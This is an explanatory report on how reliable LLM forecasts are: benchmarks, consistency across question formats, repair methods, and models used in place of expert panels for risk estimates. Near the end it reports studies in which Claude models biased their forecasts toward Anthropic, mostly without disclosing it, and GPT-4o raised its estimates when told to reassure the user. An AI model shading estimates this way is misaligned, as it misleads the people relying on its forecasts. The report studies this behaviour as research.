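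A different approach is to estimate the model's whole distribution over possible values and calculate both answers from it. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B, an old and fairly small model, a series of numbers to continue. They sampled its next number 100 times to estimate the distribution. Then they trained probes to predict that distribution from the model's internal activity before it wrote any digits.

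The probes estimated the median closely, with an average squared error of 0.006 on values between −1 and 1, compared with 0.035 when the average of the series was used as the prediction. Other probes estimated seven quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%, and the spread of these estimates closely matched that of the sampled answers. A researcher could draw a curve through the quantiles and use it to calculate both a 90% interval and the probability of exceeding any threshold. The interval and the probability would then agree because they come from the same curve.

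The curve describes what the model would write, which may be far from what will happen. If the model's answers are too concentrated, the interval and the threshold probability will both be overconfident. The probes were also less well calibrated on data unlike their training data, and continuing a list of numbers is much simpler than forecasting a political or economic event. For such events, the curve might depend on the wording of the prompt, since the probe reads the model's activity after the model has processed the question.

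## Do accuracy and consistency vouch for each other?

Accuracy and consistency tend to go together in forecasting systems, but neither guarantees the other. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the main forecasting benchmarks, but this doesn't guarantee that their answers agree across question formats. Researchers also can't be sure that a system's forecasts about 2060 are accurate just because they are consistent.

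### What the benchmarks ask

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows when the systems answer. Dataset questions come from time series such as share prices, interest rates and temperatures, and most are about whether a figure will have risen by a later date. Market questions come from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket and cover events such as elections and bankruptcies. All the questions are yes/no, and the Brier score measures accuracy.

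The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value means that the test didn't detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

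The main objections to the comparison are that superforecasters last took part in 2024 and that it therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a race that ended two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

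The other objection is that a system could do well on market questions by copying the current market price, which the benchmark supplies. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that at least 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying wouldn't help with questions that have no market.

Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots compete with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places.

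FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, asks about recent events so that it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. Its benchmark, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions, and the agents can search only a frozen copy of the web from before each outcome. This fails if a model learned the outcomes in training. Claude Opus 5 has the latest training cutoff on the leaderboard, so FutureSearch asked it about five events from May 2026, such as who won the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. BTF-3 has no human forecasters for comparison.

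Most questions on each of these benchmarks resolve within weeks or months. FutureSearch's method can't test ten-year forecasts, because a current model given a question from 2016 would already have been trained on text about the decade that followed.

### A score in one format

ForecastBench scores only yes/no answers, although the Forecasting Research Institute has announced plans for questions that ask for quantiles. The Metaculus tournaments and BTF-3 ask for numbers as well as yes/no answers. FutureSearch scores the numerical answers with a version of the Brier score for whole distributions (lower is better), and some agents rank differently on numerical questions than on yes/no questions.

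| Agent | Yes/no questions | Numeric questions |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's combined forecast | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.116 | 0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 0.137 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.139 | 0.134 |

GPT-6 Astra is fifth on yes/no questions and third on numeric ones, while Muse Spark drops from fourth to seventh, behind an agent that the table leaves out. The margins of error overlap for many of these agents, so chance could explain some of the changes in rank. The two sets of questions also cover different events, so an agent could do well on both and still contradict itself whenever it was asked about one event in both formats.

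Models can also forecast one kind of yes/no question less well than another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. A conditional question asks, for example, how likely a stock market crash is *if* the Democrats win the next election.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) provides the best existing material for comparing formats. It gave models a report on the first 60 turns of a game of Freeciv, in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The models then forecast the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. One question asks whether the Komi civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. A matching question asks how many cities Komi will have at that turn, and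 the model answers with its 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles.

Of nine models that Lee and colleagues compared closely, GPT-5.1 had the best average on yes/no questions and o3 had the best on quantiles. The models answered questions about turn 60 almost perfectly, so their errors came from forecasting rather than from misreading the reports.

Lee and colleagues scored the formats separately and did not check whether one model's two answers agreed, though their paired questions would allow it. If a model puts the median at 22 cities and the 75% quantile at 27, the chance of more than 25 cities must be between 25% and 50%, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the same model answers 15% to the yes/no question, its two answers are inconsistent.

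Lee and colleagues suggest that replaying the same saved game many times with different random numbers could also show which answer was better. If Komi had more than 25 cities in 36 of 100 replays, the true chance would be about 36%, and the probability implied by the quantiles would be closer to it than the 15% answer. Ordinary benchmarks can't measure a probability this way because real events happen only once.

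The benchmark doesn't yet include questions about when something will happen, but the game records the turn on which each civilisation completes a wonder, such as the Great Wall. Researchers could ask models for the chance that Komi completes a certain wonder by turn 150, and for the turn by which that chance reaches 50%. This would provide the missing comparison between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, with turns in place of years. A result from a game with fixed rules might not hold for politics or technology.

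### Do probabilities rise with later deadlines?

ForecastBench seems to offer another ready-made test, because it asks the same dataset question about several dates, up to eight according to Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). If the chance of an event by March is 10%, the chance by June can't be 5%.

Most dataset questions can't test this rule because they ask whether a figure will be higher on a certain date, not whether it will be higher at any point up to then. A temperature can be above today's level next week and below it next month, so a lower probability for the later date is not a contradiction.

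A few questions suit the test, such as whether a vaccine for *Fusobacterium* infection would be developed by 15 December 2024. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a check of these questions.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, came close to comparing forecasts for the same question across dates. Their test set, taken from ForecastBench, keeps the different dates for each dataset question, but they put each date in its own group of related questions and checked for contradictions only within groups.

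### An average can hide large changes

Another way to study wording is to change the prompt and see whether accuracy changes. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models with 100 questions from ForecastBench. The plain prompt asked only for a percentage. Others also told the model, for example, to start with how often similar events have happened, to beware of overconfidence or to take a deep breath.

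In the main analysis, none of the 37 alternative prompts was significantly better on average than the plain prompt, and two were significantly worse. One of those two, a prompt to use Bayesian reasoning, raised the Brier score by 0.030. Forecasts made with it averaged 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain prompt. But bolder forecasts aren't always worse. With a prompt to reason step by step, forecasts averaged 17 points from 50%, and the score, if anything, improved slightly.

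These averages don't show that the individual forecasts were stable. Suppose two events both happen. With one prompt, a model gives the first a 70% chance and the second a 50% chance. With another prompt, it gives 50% and 70%.

| | First event | Second event | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 70% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Prompt 2 | 50% | 70% | 0.17 |

Both forecasts moved by 20 points, in opposite directions, and the average didn't change. Someone who needed only the first forecast would get a very different answer depending on the prompt.

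The score can also stay the same when all the forecasts move in one direction. If the first event happens and the second doesn't, forecasts of 70% and 50% have an average score of 0.17, and so do forecasts of 50% and 30%. Lowering both forecasts worsens the score for the first event and improves the score for the second by the same amount.

The results suggest that many individual forecasts moved. When Schoenegger and colleagues told models to start from the frequency of similar events, the average Brier score improved by only 0.016, but the score changes on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.106. For a forecast that starts at 50%, a change of that size is a move of 10 to 12 percentage points. The standard deviation for the other prompts ranged from 0.07 to 0.17. Some of the movement may be random. The researchers used the setting that makes models' answers most repeatable,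 but they didn't repeat the plain prompt to measure the remaining variation.

In a second study with six models, one prompt had the model state odds, consider how they would change if certain related statements were true, and convert the final odds to a percentage. The average forecast was 50%, compared with 38% on the same questions for a prompt that combined two instructions about how often similar events happen. The odds prompt was also significantly less accurate than the plain prompt. It's unclear whether the odds caused the difference, because the prompt also made the model consider several hypothetical cases.

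### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Accuracy should bring some consistency. If all of a forecaster's probabilities are within two points of the correct ones, its probabilities for an event and its opposite will add up to within four points of 100%. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since consistent answers can all be wrong. In practice, Paleka and colleagues found moderate correlations between consistency and accuracy that varied greatly between consistency rules, and Andrews and Sarkar found a strong correlation for stock forecasts.

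FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* also reports a strong correlation between accuracy and consistency, for nine agents that answered the same 1,430 yes/no questions from BTF-3. Its consistency measure also covers forecasts that are logically compatible but implausible together. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts break no rule of probability, because 7% is less than 8%. But they imply that if Russia invades any of these countries, there is an 88% chance that it invades Austria, which is absurd.

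FutureSearch has a language model look for problems like this in groups of related questions and revise the forecasts. The model goes through the questions in date order, so it can't use later questions to correct earlier forecasts. An agent's inconsistency is how far the revisions move its forecasts on average, in percentage points per question. It was 0.96 for Claude Opus 5, the most accurate agent, and 2.04 for Claude Sonnet 5, the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

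With only nine agents, the margin of error is wide. If the agents were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.97, but they aren't fully independent, because some of them use the same model with different software. Still, the differences between agents were significant in 26 of the 36 pairs on this measure, compared with 22 on Brier scores, which measure accuracy.

The revised forecasts were also slightly more accurate. All nine agents improved, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031 on the Brier score, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Sonnet 5 improved the most, by about 2% of its score. The less consistent agents generally gained more, partly because more consistent forecasts need only small revisions, which can't produce large gains.

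There is reason for caution because FutureSearch offers its own forecaster to customers, keeps the details of how it works private, and benefits if people believe its methods improve forecasts. However, readers can inspect the revisions for five of the nine agents, along with the reasons for them.

A bigger problem is that a language model determines what counts as inconsistent, and that model has its own predictions about Russia and Austria. If it is a good forecaster, it will tend to move bad forecasts further than good ones, even if it never compares one question with another. The measure would then predict accuracy because it records how far an agent's forecasts are from those of a competent second forecaster.

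Researchers could test this by having the same model revise each forecast without seeing related questions. If the size of those revisions predicted accuracy equally well, consistency would have little to do with the result.

The same feature may explain why this repair helped when the more mechanical one in ArbitrageForecaster often didn't. When two answers conflict, a model can identify the wrong one, such as 7% for an invasion of Austria, but the formula can't. The model can also correct forecasts that break no rule, which a formula would leave unchanged.

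### How often do the best systems break the rules?

FutureSearch used this broader measure partly because, in its experience, frontier agents "rarely fail" simple logical checks. That seems to conflict with the experiment by Filbry and colleagues, which gave models single prompts. For most combinations of model and rule, the models contradicted themselves in over half the scenarios.

The difference may be partly due to what counts as a failure. Filbry and colleagues counted even a one-point deviation, while FutureSearch accepts sums that are nearly 100% and gives no failure rate. FutureSearch's agents are also newer than some of the models in that experiment. They spend several minutes on each question and read dozens of web pages, and agents that find the same evidence each time should give more similar answers. But Yuan and colleagues' results show that research alone isn't enough to remove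 contradictions.

Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with a search tool on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each one, including its opposite and, where possible, a full set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately. The typical gap between 100% and the sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite was about 22 percentage points (an average squared gap of 0.047). For sets of alternatives, the typical gap was about 47 points (0.224).

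Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the typical gap doesn't show how often the model failed. The result would also be 0.047 if GPT-5.1 had a gap of 80 points on about 7.3% of the pairs and satisfied the rule exactly on the rest. This could happen if the model occasionally overlooked the word "not" and forecast the original event twice.

Yuan and colleagues also averaged ten runs of each question, which helps to separate random variation from stable contradictions. If the runs are independent, averaging should cut the random part of the squared gap to a tenth and leave the stable part unchanged. For opposites, the squared gap fell by 76%, so about 85% of the original gap was random. For sets of alternatives, it fell by only 21%, so about a quarter was random.

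| Rule | One run | Average of ten runs | Random share of the squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.047 | 0.011 | about 85% |
| A full set of alternatives | 0.224 | 0.176 | about 24% |

A pull towards 50% could explain this pattern. The errors cancel when a model forecasts an event and its opposite, but most of the events in a set of six alternatives are unlikely, so the pull raises the total of their forecasts. In the earlier example, where a model answers 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 10 points, forecasts for six alternatives would add up to 140%.

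GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and the agents in FutureSearch's comparison may well do better than it did. FutureSearch could test this by giving its agents the opposites of the questions in BTF-3. Benchmarks contain few exact opposites unless someone adds them, so agents may also rarely fail such checks because they rarely face them.

### What happens when you repair the contradictions?

The simplest repair is to replace a set of inconsistent forecasts with the nearest consistent set, a method called *projection*. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who sees a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least one percentage point, and a 50% chance that the same candidate wins by at least five. The second event can't be more likely than the first, so projection changes both forecasts to 45%.

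Projection never worsens the average Brier score for the whole set, though it can worsen the score for a single question. The actual outcomes, coded as 0 and 1, are a consistent set of answers, and moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set always brings them closer to those outcomes.

| Result | Both questions, before | Both questions, after | First question, before | First question, after |
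|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses, or wins by less than 1 point | 0.2050 | 0.2025 | 0.1600 | 0.2025 |
| Wins by 1 to 5 points | 0.3050 | 0.2525 | 0.3600 | 0.3025 |
| Wins by at least 5 points | 0.3050 | 0.3025 | 0.3600 | 0.3025 |

The guarantee doesn't cover the usual case, in which people care about one question and use the related ones only to check it. If the related forecasts are less accurate than the original, projection may make the original forecast worse. GPT-5.1 did forecast opposites less accurately, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 for the original questions. This supports the earlier suggestion that correcting for negation made ArbitrageForecaster worse because opposites are harder to judge.

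To repair GPT-5.1's forecasts, Yuan and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read about seven related questions together, along with GPT-5.1's probability and reasoning for each. The small model then answers "yes" or "no" to one question at a time, and its probability of writing "yes" becomes the new forecast. The training rewarded accuracy and consistency and penalised large departures from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

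The table compares this repair with several others and with versions of it that leave out one component. The figures are changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. The third column covers opposites and sets of alternatives, and the fourth covers events where one implies another, such as the two margins of victory.

| Method | Brier score | Sums that should be 100% | Events that imply one another |
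|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model, ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Trained model, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| GPT-5.1 with the trained model's prompt | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
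| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Moving forecasts away from 50% | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |

The trained model made forecasts both more accurate and more consistent, but the consistency doesn't seem to have caused the accuracy. The model was just as accurate without the penalty for inconsistency, and about as accurate when it read ten runs of the same question and no related questions. Removing GPT-5.1's reasoning, however, eliminated most of the accuracy gain. Yuan and colleagues removed only one component at a time, so either the penalty or the related questions might still improve accuracy when the other is missing.

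Training for accuracy alone also cut the contradictions in sums by about half. This fits the idea that better forecasts tend to be more consistent, but that making forecasts more consistent doesn't necessarily make them better. The result also weakens the case that FutureSearch's correlation reflects consistency specifically, because a model that reads the reasoning behind a forecast can improve it without considering any other question.

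When Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to make its probabilities consistent, the revised probabilities were perfectly consistent but less accurate. That prompt included the questions and the probabilities but none of the reasoning behind them. When the model received the reasoning and answered one question at a time, its accuracy improved but many contradictions remained. A user who asks a chatbot to fix contradictory forecasts may well get consistent forecasts that are less accurate.

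Averaging ten runs is still a strong alternative to the trained model. It improved accuracy by less, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.21). It needs no training or related questions, although it removes far fewer of the stable contradictions.

The last row of the table shows the correction that Alur and colleagues use, which moves every forecast away from 50%. It made GPT-5.1 slightly less accurate, so a correction that helps one system may not help another. It can also magnify contradictions. If a model gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, the correction raises both to about 67%, and their sum rises from 120% to about 134%.

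### Consistent but empty answers

Even if nobody corrects them, contradictions can reveal bad forecasts without data on outcomes. If the probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 123%, as Gemini's did for a blockade of Taiwan, at least one of them is wrong by 11.5 points or more. But two forecasts can add up to exactly 100% and both be far off, so consistency alone doesn't show that forecasts are accurate.

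This becomes a problem when developers train a model to pass the audit, because answering 50% to everything satisfies many of the rules. FutureSearch acknowledges this and says its measure depends on the individual forecasts being reasonable. Its reviewing model would probably flag such answers, since giving a 50% chance to both any invasion and an invasion of Austria has the same flaw as giving them 8% and 7%. But recognizing that flaw requires knowledge of the world, not just the rules of probability.

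Adding more consistency rules doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that gives 50% to each of four alternatives, exactly one of which must be true, is inconsistent because the probabilities sum to 200%. It could become consistent by giving 25% to each alternative and 75% to its opposite, without learning anything about the question. Any probability distribution satisfies all the rules, including one that ignores the evidence.

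A penalty based on Dutch books can make empty answers even more attractive. Under the logarithmic measure that Paleka and colleagues use, answers of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite have a penalty of 0.057. Answers of 55% and 35% also add up to 90%, ten points short of 100%, but their penalty is only 0.010. A model can therefore reduce its penalty by more than 80% just by giving vaguer answers. The penalty in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* made a model more accurate, so this danger isn't inevitable, but developers need to check for it.

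Yuan and colleagues guard against it by giving roughly equal weight to three penalties: the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, the squared distance from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and the size of the contradictions. For an event and its opposite, that size is the squared gap between the sum of their probabilities and 100%.

Suppose the original forecasts are 80% for an event and 40% for its opposite, and events like this one happen 80% of the time. The table shows the average penalty for several possible answers. The total uses weights of 0.33 for accuracy, 0.34 for distance and 0.33 for contradiction.

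| Event | Opposite | Accuracy | Distance | Contradiction | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 0.160 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.066 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.170 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.058 |

If contradiction were the only penalty, the last three rows would be equally good, and the model could answer 50%. With all three penalties, answering 50% is worse than keeping the contradictory answers, and the best option in these rows is 75% and 25%.

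The accuracy penalty can't be calculated without an outcome, and a question about 2060 doesn't have one yet. A developer could train a model on short-term questions and hope that the benefit carries over to distant ones. Training directly on distant questions would leave only the other two penalties, which would push the forecasts in this example towards 70% and 30%, the consistent pair closest to the original forecasts. The repair would then be no better than projection, and its accuracy would depend on those original forecasts.

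## How far can a model's risk estimate be trusted?

Researchers can score a forecast of next month's share price within weeks, but a model's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2060 could influence decisions for decades before anyone knows whether it was reasonable. Until then, readers have little to judge it by except the number and the question the model was asked.

Regulators increasingly want such numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that there is no consensus on what it should involve. Panels of human experts are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models instead.

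### A language model in place of an expert panel

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI could add to the losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money. The method has six steps:

1. The researchers divide the yearly loss into four factors: the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group attempts, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. An attack needs every one of its stages to succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage.
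2. They estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives criminals no real help, using past cases and data from police, government agencies and security companies.
3. They choose five hacking problems of increasing difficulty from a standard test. The hardest problem an AI can solve serves as the measure of its ability.
4. They have Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts. Each simulated expert analyses the hacking problem, considers how an AI that could solve it would help the criminals, and estimates the new value of a factor, with a range.
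5. A human expert checks the answers for implausible values.
6. A computer program draws random values for the factors from the estimated ranges and multiplies them. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

Nine human experts estimated the same factors as Claude for the ransomware case. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the factors compounds these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total losses could be more than ten times Claude's.

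Claude's estimates were also inconsistent across hacking problems of different difficulty. The prompt said that the AI could solve the named problem and all the easier ones, so naming a harder problem should never lower the estimate of how much the AI helps criminals. For some factors, the estimate fell anyway, which is like giving a lower probability for a later deadline. The human experts' estimate of total risk rose steadily with difficulty, but they saw all five problems together, which may have helped them stay consistent.

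The form of the answer caused another problem. In two of the nine cases, the calculation implied that current AI *reduces* expected losses. Claude's explanations gave one reason, which was that unreliable AI tools might get in the attackers' way. But Murray and colleagues also noticed that Claude often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones in the original estimates. For quantities, they use a curve whose mean is

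(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose that, without AI, the most likely damage is $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $20 million and a mean of $4.8 million. If Claude then answers that AI raises the most likely damage to $2.2 million, with a range of $1.5 million to $3.5 million, the mean falls to $2.3 million. The mean drops by about half even though Claude's best guess went up by 10%, because Claude's range leaves out the rare, very costly attacks.

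Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), lists several checks on the simulated experts, such as changing the attackers' skill or replacing one hacking test with a similar one. Replacing the test changed the estimates by no more than 3.6 percentage points. None of the listed checks involves asking the simulated experts for the same quantity in another form, such as the chance that a stage of the attack fails.

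Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, came closer to a test of wording when they repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In one question, they asked for the average ransom. According to the background material, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question could therefore mean the average among victims who pay ($550,000) or the average across all victims (30% of $550,000, which is $165,000).

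The human experts used the first meaning, but four of the five simulated experts on each model's panel used the second. When Lorenz and Fritz specified the first meaning, GPT-5.1's median estimate for the least capable AI rose from $180,000 to $575,000, and Claude's rose from $175,000 to $575,000.

The two wordings led the models to estimate different quantities, so their answers weren't contradictory. But anyone who saw only the first result would have had a figure less than a third of the intended one, and models from two companies would have seemed to confirm it. Letting the simulated experts see a summary of each other's answers made this problem worse. The only expert on Claude's panel that had started from the right figure lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because the estimate was an outlier.

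### Why risk estimates are easy to move

Many of the risks that matter most have small probabilities, and the answer format can change a small probability by a large factor. College graduates' median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events. More ordinary changes in format can matter too. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts' median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Suppose a model's estimate is also 0.3%, but the form accepts only whole percentages and the model enters 1%. At a constant yearly rate, the chance over 24 years rises from 7% to 21%.

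Risk models that multiply probabilities can magnify a small shift in those probabilities. If an attack has ten stages, each with an 80% chance of success, the attack succeeds 11% of the time. If a different question format raises every answer to 85%, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. Independent random errors of five points would partly cancel and typically change the result by about a fifth, but a format effect can push all ten answers in the same direction.

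Distant events are harder to forecast in any format. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) discusses Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, whose accuracy fell as events became more distant. The study's data could not settle whether forecasts beyond three to five years are useless. Models' forecasts also seem to become less stable at long range. GPT-OSS-120B's answers about stock returns were less coherent for a day two to ten years away than for the next day, though longer prompts may be part of the reason. Lorenz and Fritz had two models answer a survey previously given to experts on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Under strong warming, the models' medians were nearly the same for 2050 but differed by a factor of 2.6 for 2300.

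The wording of a question can affect a forecast more when there are few comparable cases. Forecasters often start from how similar situations turned out, and FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes AI agents that kept relying on a historical pattern after circumstances had changed. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the model first has to choose what to compare it with. A question about "losing control of AI" may lead it to start from the base rate of industrial accidents, while one about "AI taking over" may lead it to start from the very different base rate of coups or invasions.

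### From a date to a yearly rate

Policymakers often need a risk per year, for example to compare it with the yearly cost of a safety measure. If a model's forecasts for different dates conflict, converting them into yearly rates can produce very different estimates of the risk.

Suppose that in 2026 a model gives a disaster a 20% chance of happening by 2050. If the yearly chance r is constant, the chance of avoiding the disaster for 24 years is (1 − r)^24. Setting this equal to 80% gives r = 1 − 0.8^(1/24), or 0.93% a year. In another conversation, the model gives 2038 as the year when the chance reaches 20%. That is 12 years away, so r = 1 − 0.8^(1/12), or 1.84% a year.

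| Model's answer | Years from 2026 | Yearly chance | Chance by 2050 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% by 2050 | 24 | 0.93% | 20% |
| 20% is reached in 2038 | 12 | 1.84% | 36% |

Both answers contain the figure 20%, but the second implies twice the yearly risk. For a disaster that would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $0.93 billion a year under the first answer and $1.84 billion under the second. A measure that prevents the disaster for $1.3 billion a year would be worth buying only if the second answer is right.

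Both answers can be true only if the disaster cannot happen between 2038 and 2050. This is possible for a risk with a definite end, such as an ageing dam that will close in 2038, but hard to believe for most risks from technology.

People's forecasts can differ by this much when the question format changes. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, respondents gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 17 years when asked in one format and within 34 years when asked in the other. If the annual chance is constant, it is about 4% in the first case and 2% in the second.

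The constant rate is also an assumption. If the risk starts near zero and grows steadily, a 20% chance by 2050 could mean a 0.07% risk in the first year and 1.8% in the last. A report that gives a yearly rate should also give the original answer and the assumed pattern of risk over time.

A risk estimate with no deadline can't be converted to a yearly rate until someone chooses a period. Kauk asked 241 models about the risk of extinction or a similar disaster from AI. Their median answer was 10%, but the question named no year. A 10% risk works out to 0.44% a year if spread evenly up to 2050, or 0.14% a year if spread up to 2100.

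### What moves models' judgements of risk

The largest direct test measured models' advice about risks rather than their estimates of them. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* gave seven models 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. In each prompt, the chance of a good outcome was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, stated either as a gain ("80% chance of success") or as a loss ("20% chance of not succeeding"). The models could recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

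The recommendation differed between the two descriptions in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation 63% of the time, and the other six models did so between 22% and 33% of the time. In a follow-up with three of the models, an instruction to look past the wording reduced the rate from 34% to 23%, much less than stating both probabilities did.

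The models were given the probabilities, so this experiment can't show whether gain or loss wording would change an estimate. Its results apply to the next stage, when someone gives a model an estimated risk and asks what to do about it. The scenarios had no correct answers, so the results don't show which wording led to better advice. The models' ratings of how risky an action was differed most between wordings when success was unlikely, and least when the chance of success was 80%. The effect might therefore be small for a 1% chance of disaster (a 99% chance of avoiding it), but the experiment didn't test probabilities that extreme.

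A second test did ask for estimates. *Does the story you hand an AI decide its answer?* reports 600 forecasts by two models of whether 20 invented nations would collapse. The models reasoned either without special instructions or according to one of four theories of history. One theory moved the forecasts towards collapse across the nations, and all seven forecasts that flipped went in that direction. But the order of the nations from safest to most fragile hardly changed (correlation 0.98).

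If this holds for real countries, a model's ranking of risks may be more dependable than its probabilities. A ranking is enough to decide which country to study first, but not to decide whether any country's risk exceeds a 5% limit. The countries were fictional, so nobody can tell which theory gave the most accurate forecasts. Giving the model a theory of history also changes more than the question's format, because the theory specifies which causes are important.

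The evidence on AI itself is thinner. In a small informal test, someone asked GPT-4o for the probability that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, will be solved before 2040. The prompt said the answer was for either a researcher or a policymaker, and half the versions added that the model was trying to reassure them. Each version ran in eight separate conversations. The audience made little difference, but adding the goal of reassuring them raised the estimate by nearly 30%. Repeating the question within one conversation lowered the estimates in the versions with reassurance and raised them in the others.

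Eight runs of one old model are weak evidence, and asking the model to reassure someone partly amounts to asking for a higher number. The effect of repeating the question is more troubling, because asking again adds no information about alignment. The model may have interpreted the repetition as a sign that the user was dissatisfied with its first answer.

A larger study shows that an irrelevant detail can change a model's forecast. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. Another test asked whether any company would reach human-level AI using language models, and included a tweet that criticised such models and tagged one company. Claude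 models favoured Anthropic here too. They mostly did not disclose the influence. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases they found are small, and that the results are not a fair ranking of the models because they developed most of their tests on Claude.

### The case for using the estimates anyway

People are an imperfect standard of comparison. In an earlier study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, two panels of human experts estimated how much AI would help criminals to create malware. The panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's answers differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points. The human experts in the ransomware study also made mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked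 that figure. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability.

Models are also much easier to question repeatedly than human experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts to find nine who would take part. Each of the nine had to make 50 estimates for a single risk model, in two rounds. Lorenz and Fritz's reported experiments used 3,715 model calls and cost about $530, or 14 cents a call. At that price, asking three models six versions of a question ten times each would cost about $26. Few experts would agree to answer the same question 60 times, and those who did would remember their earlier answers.

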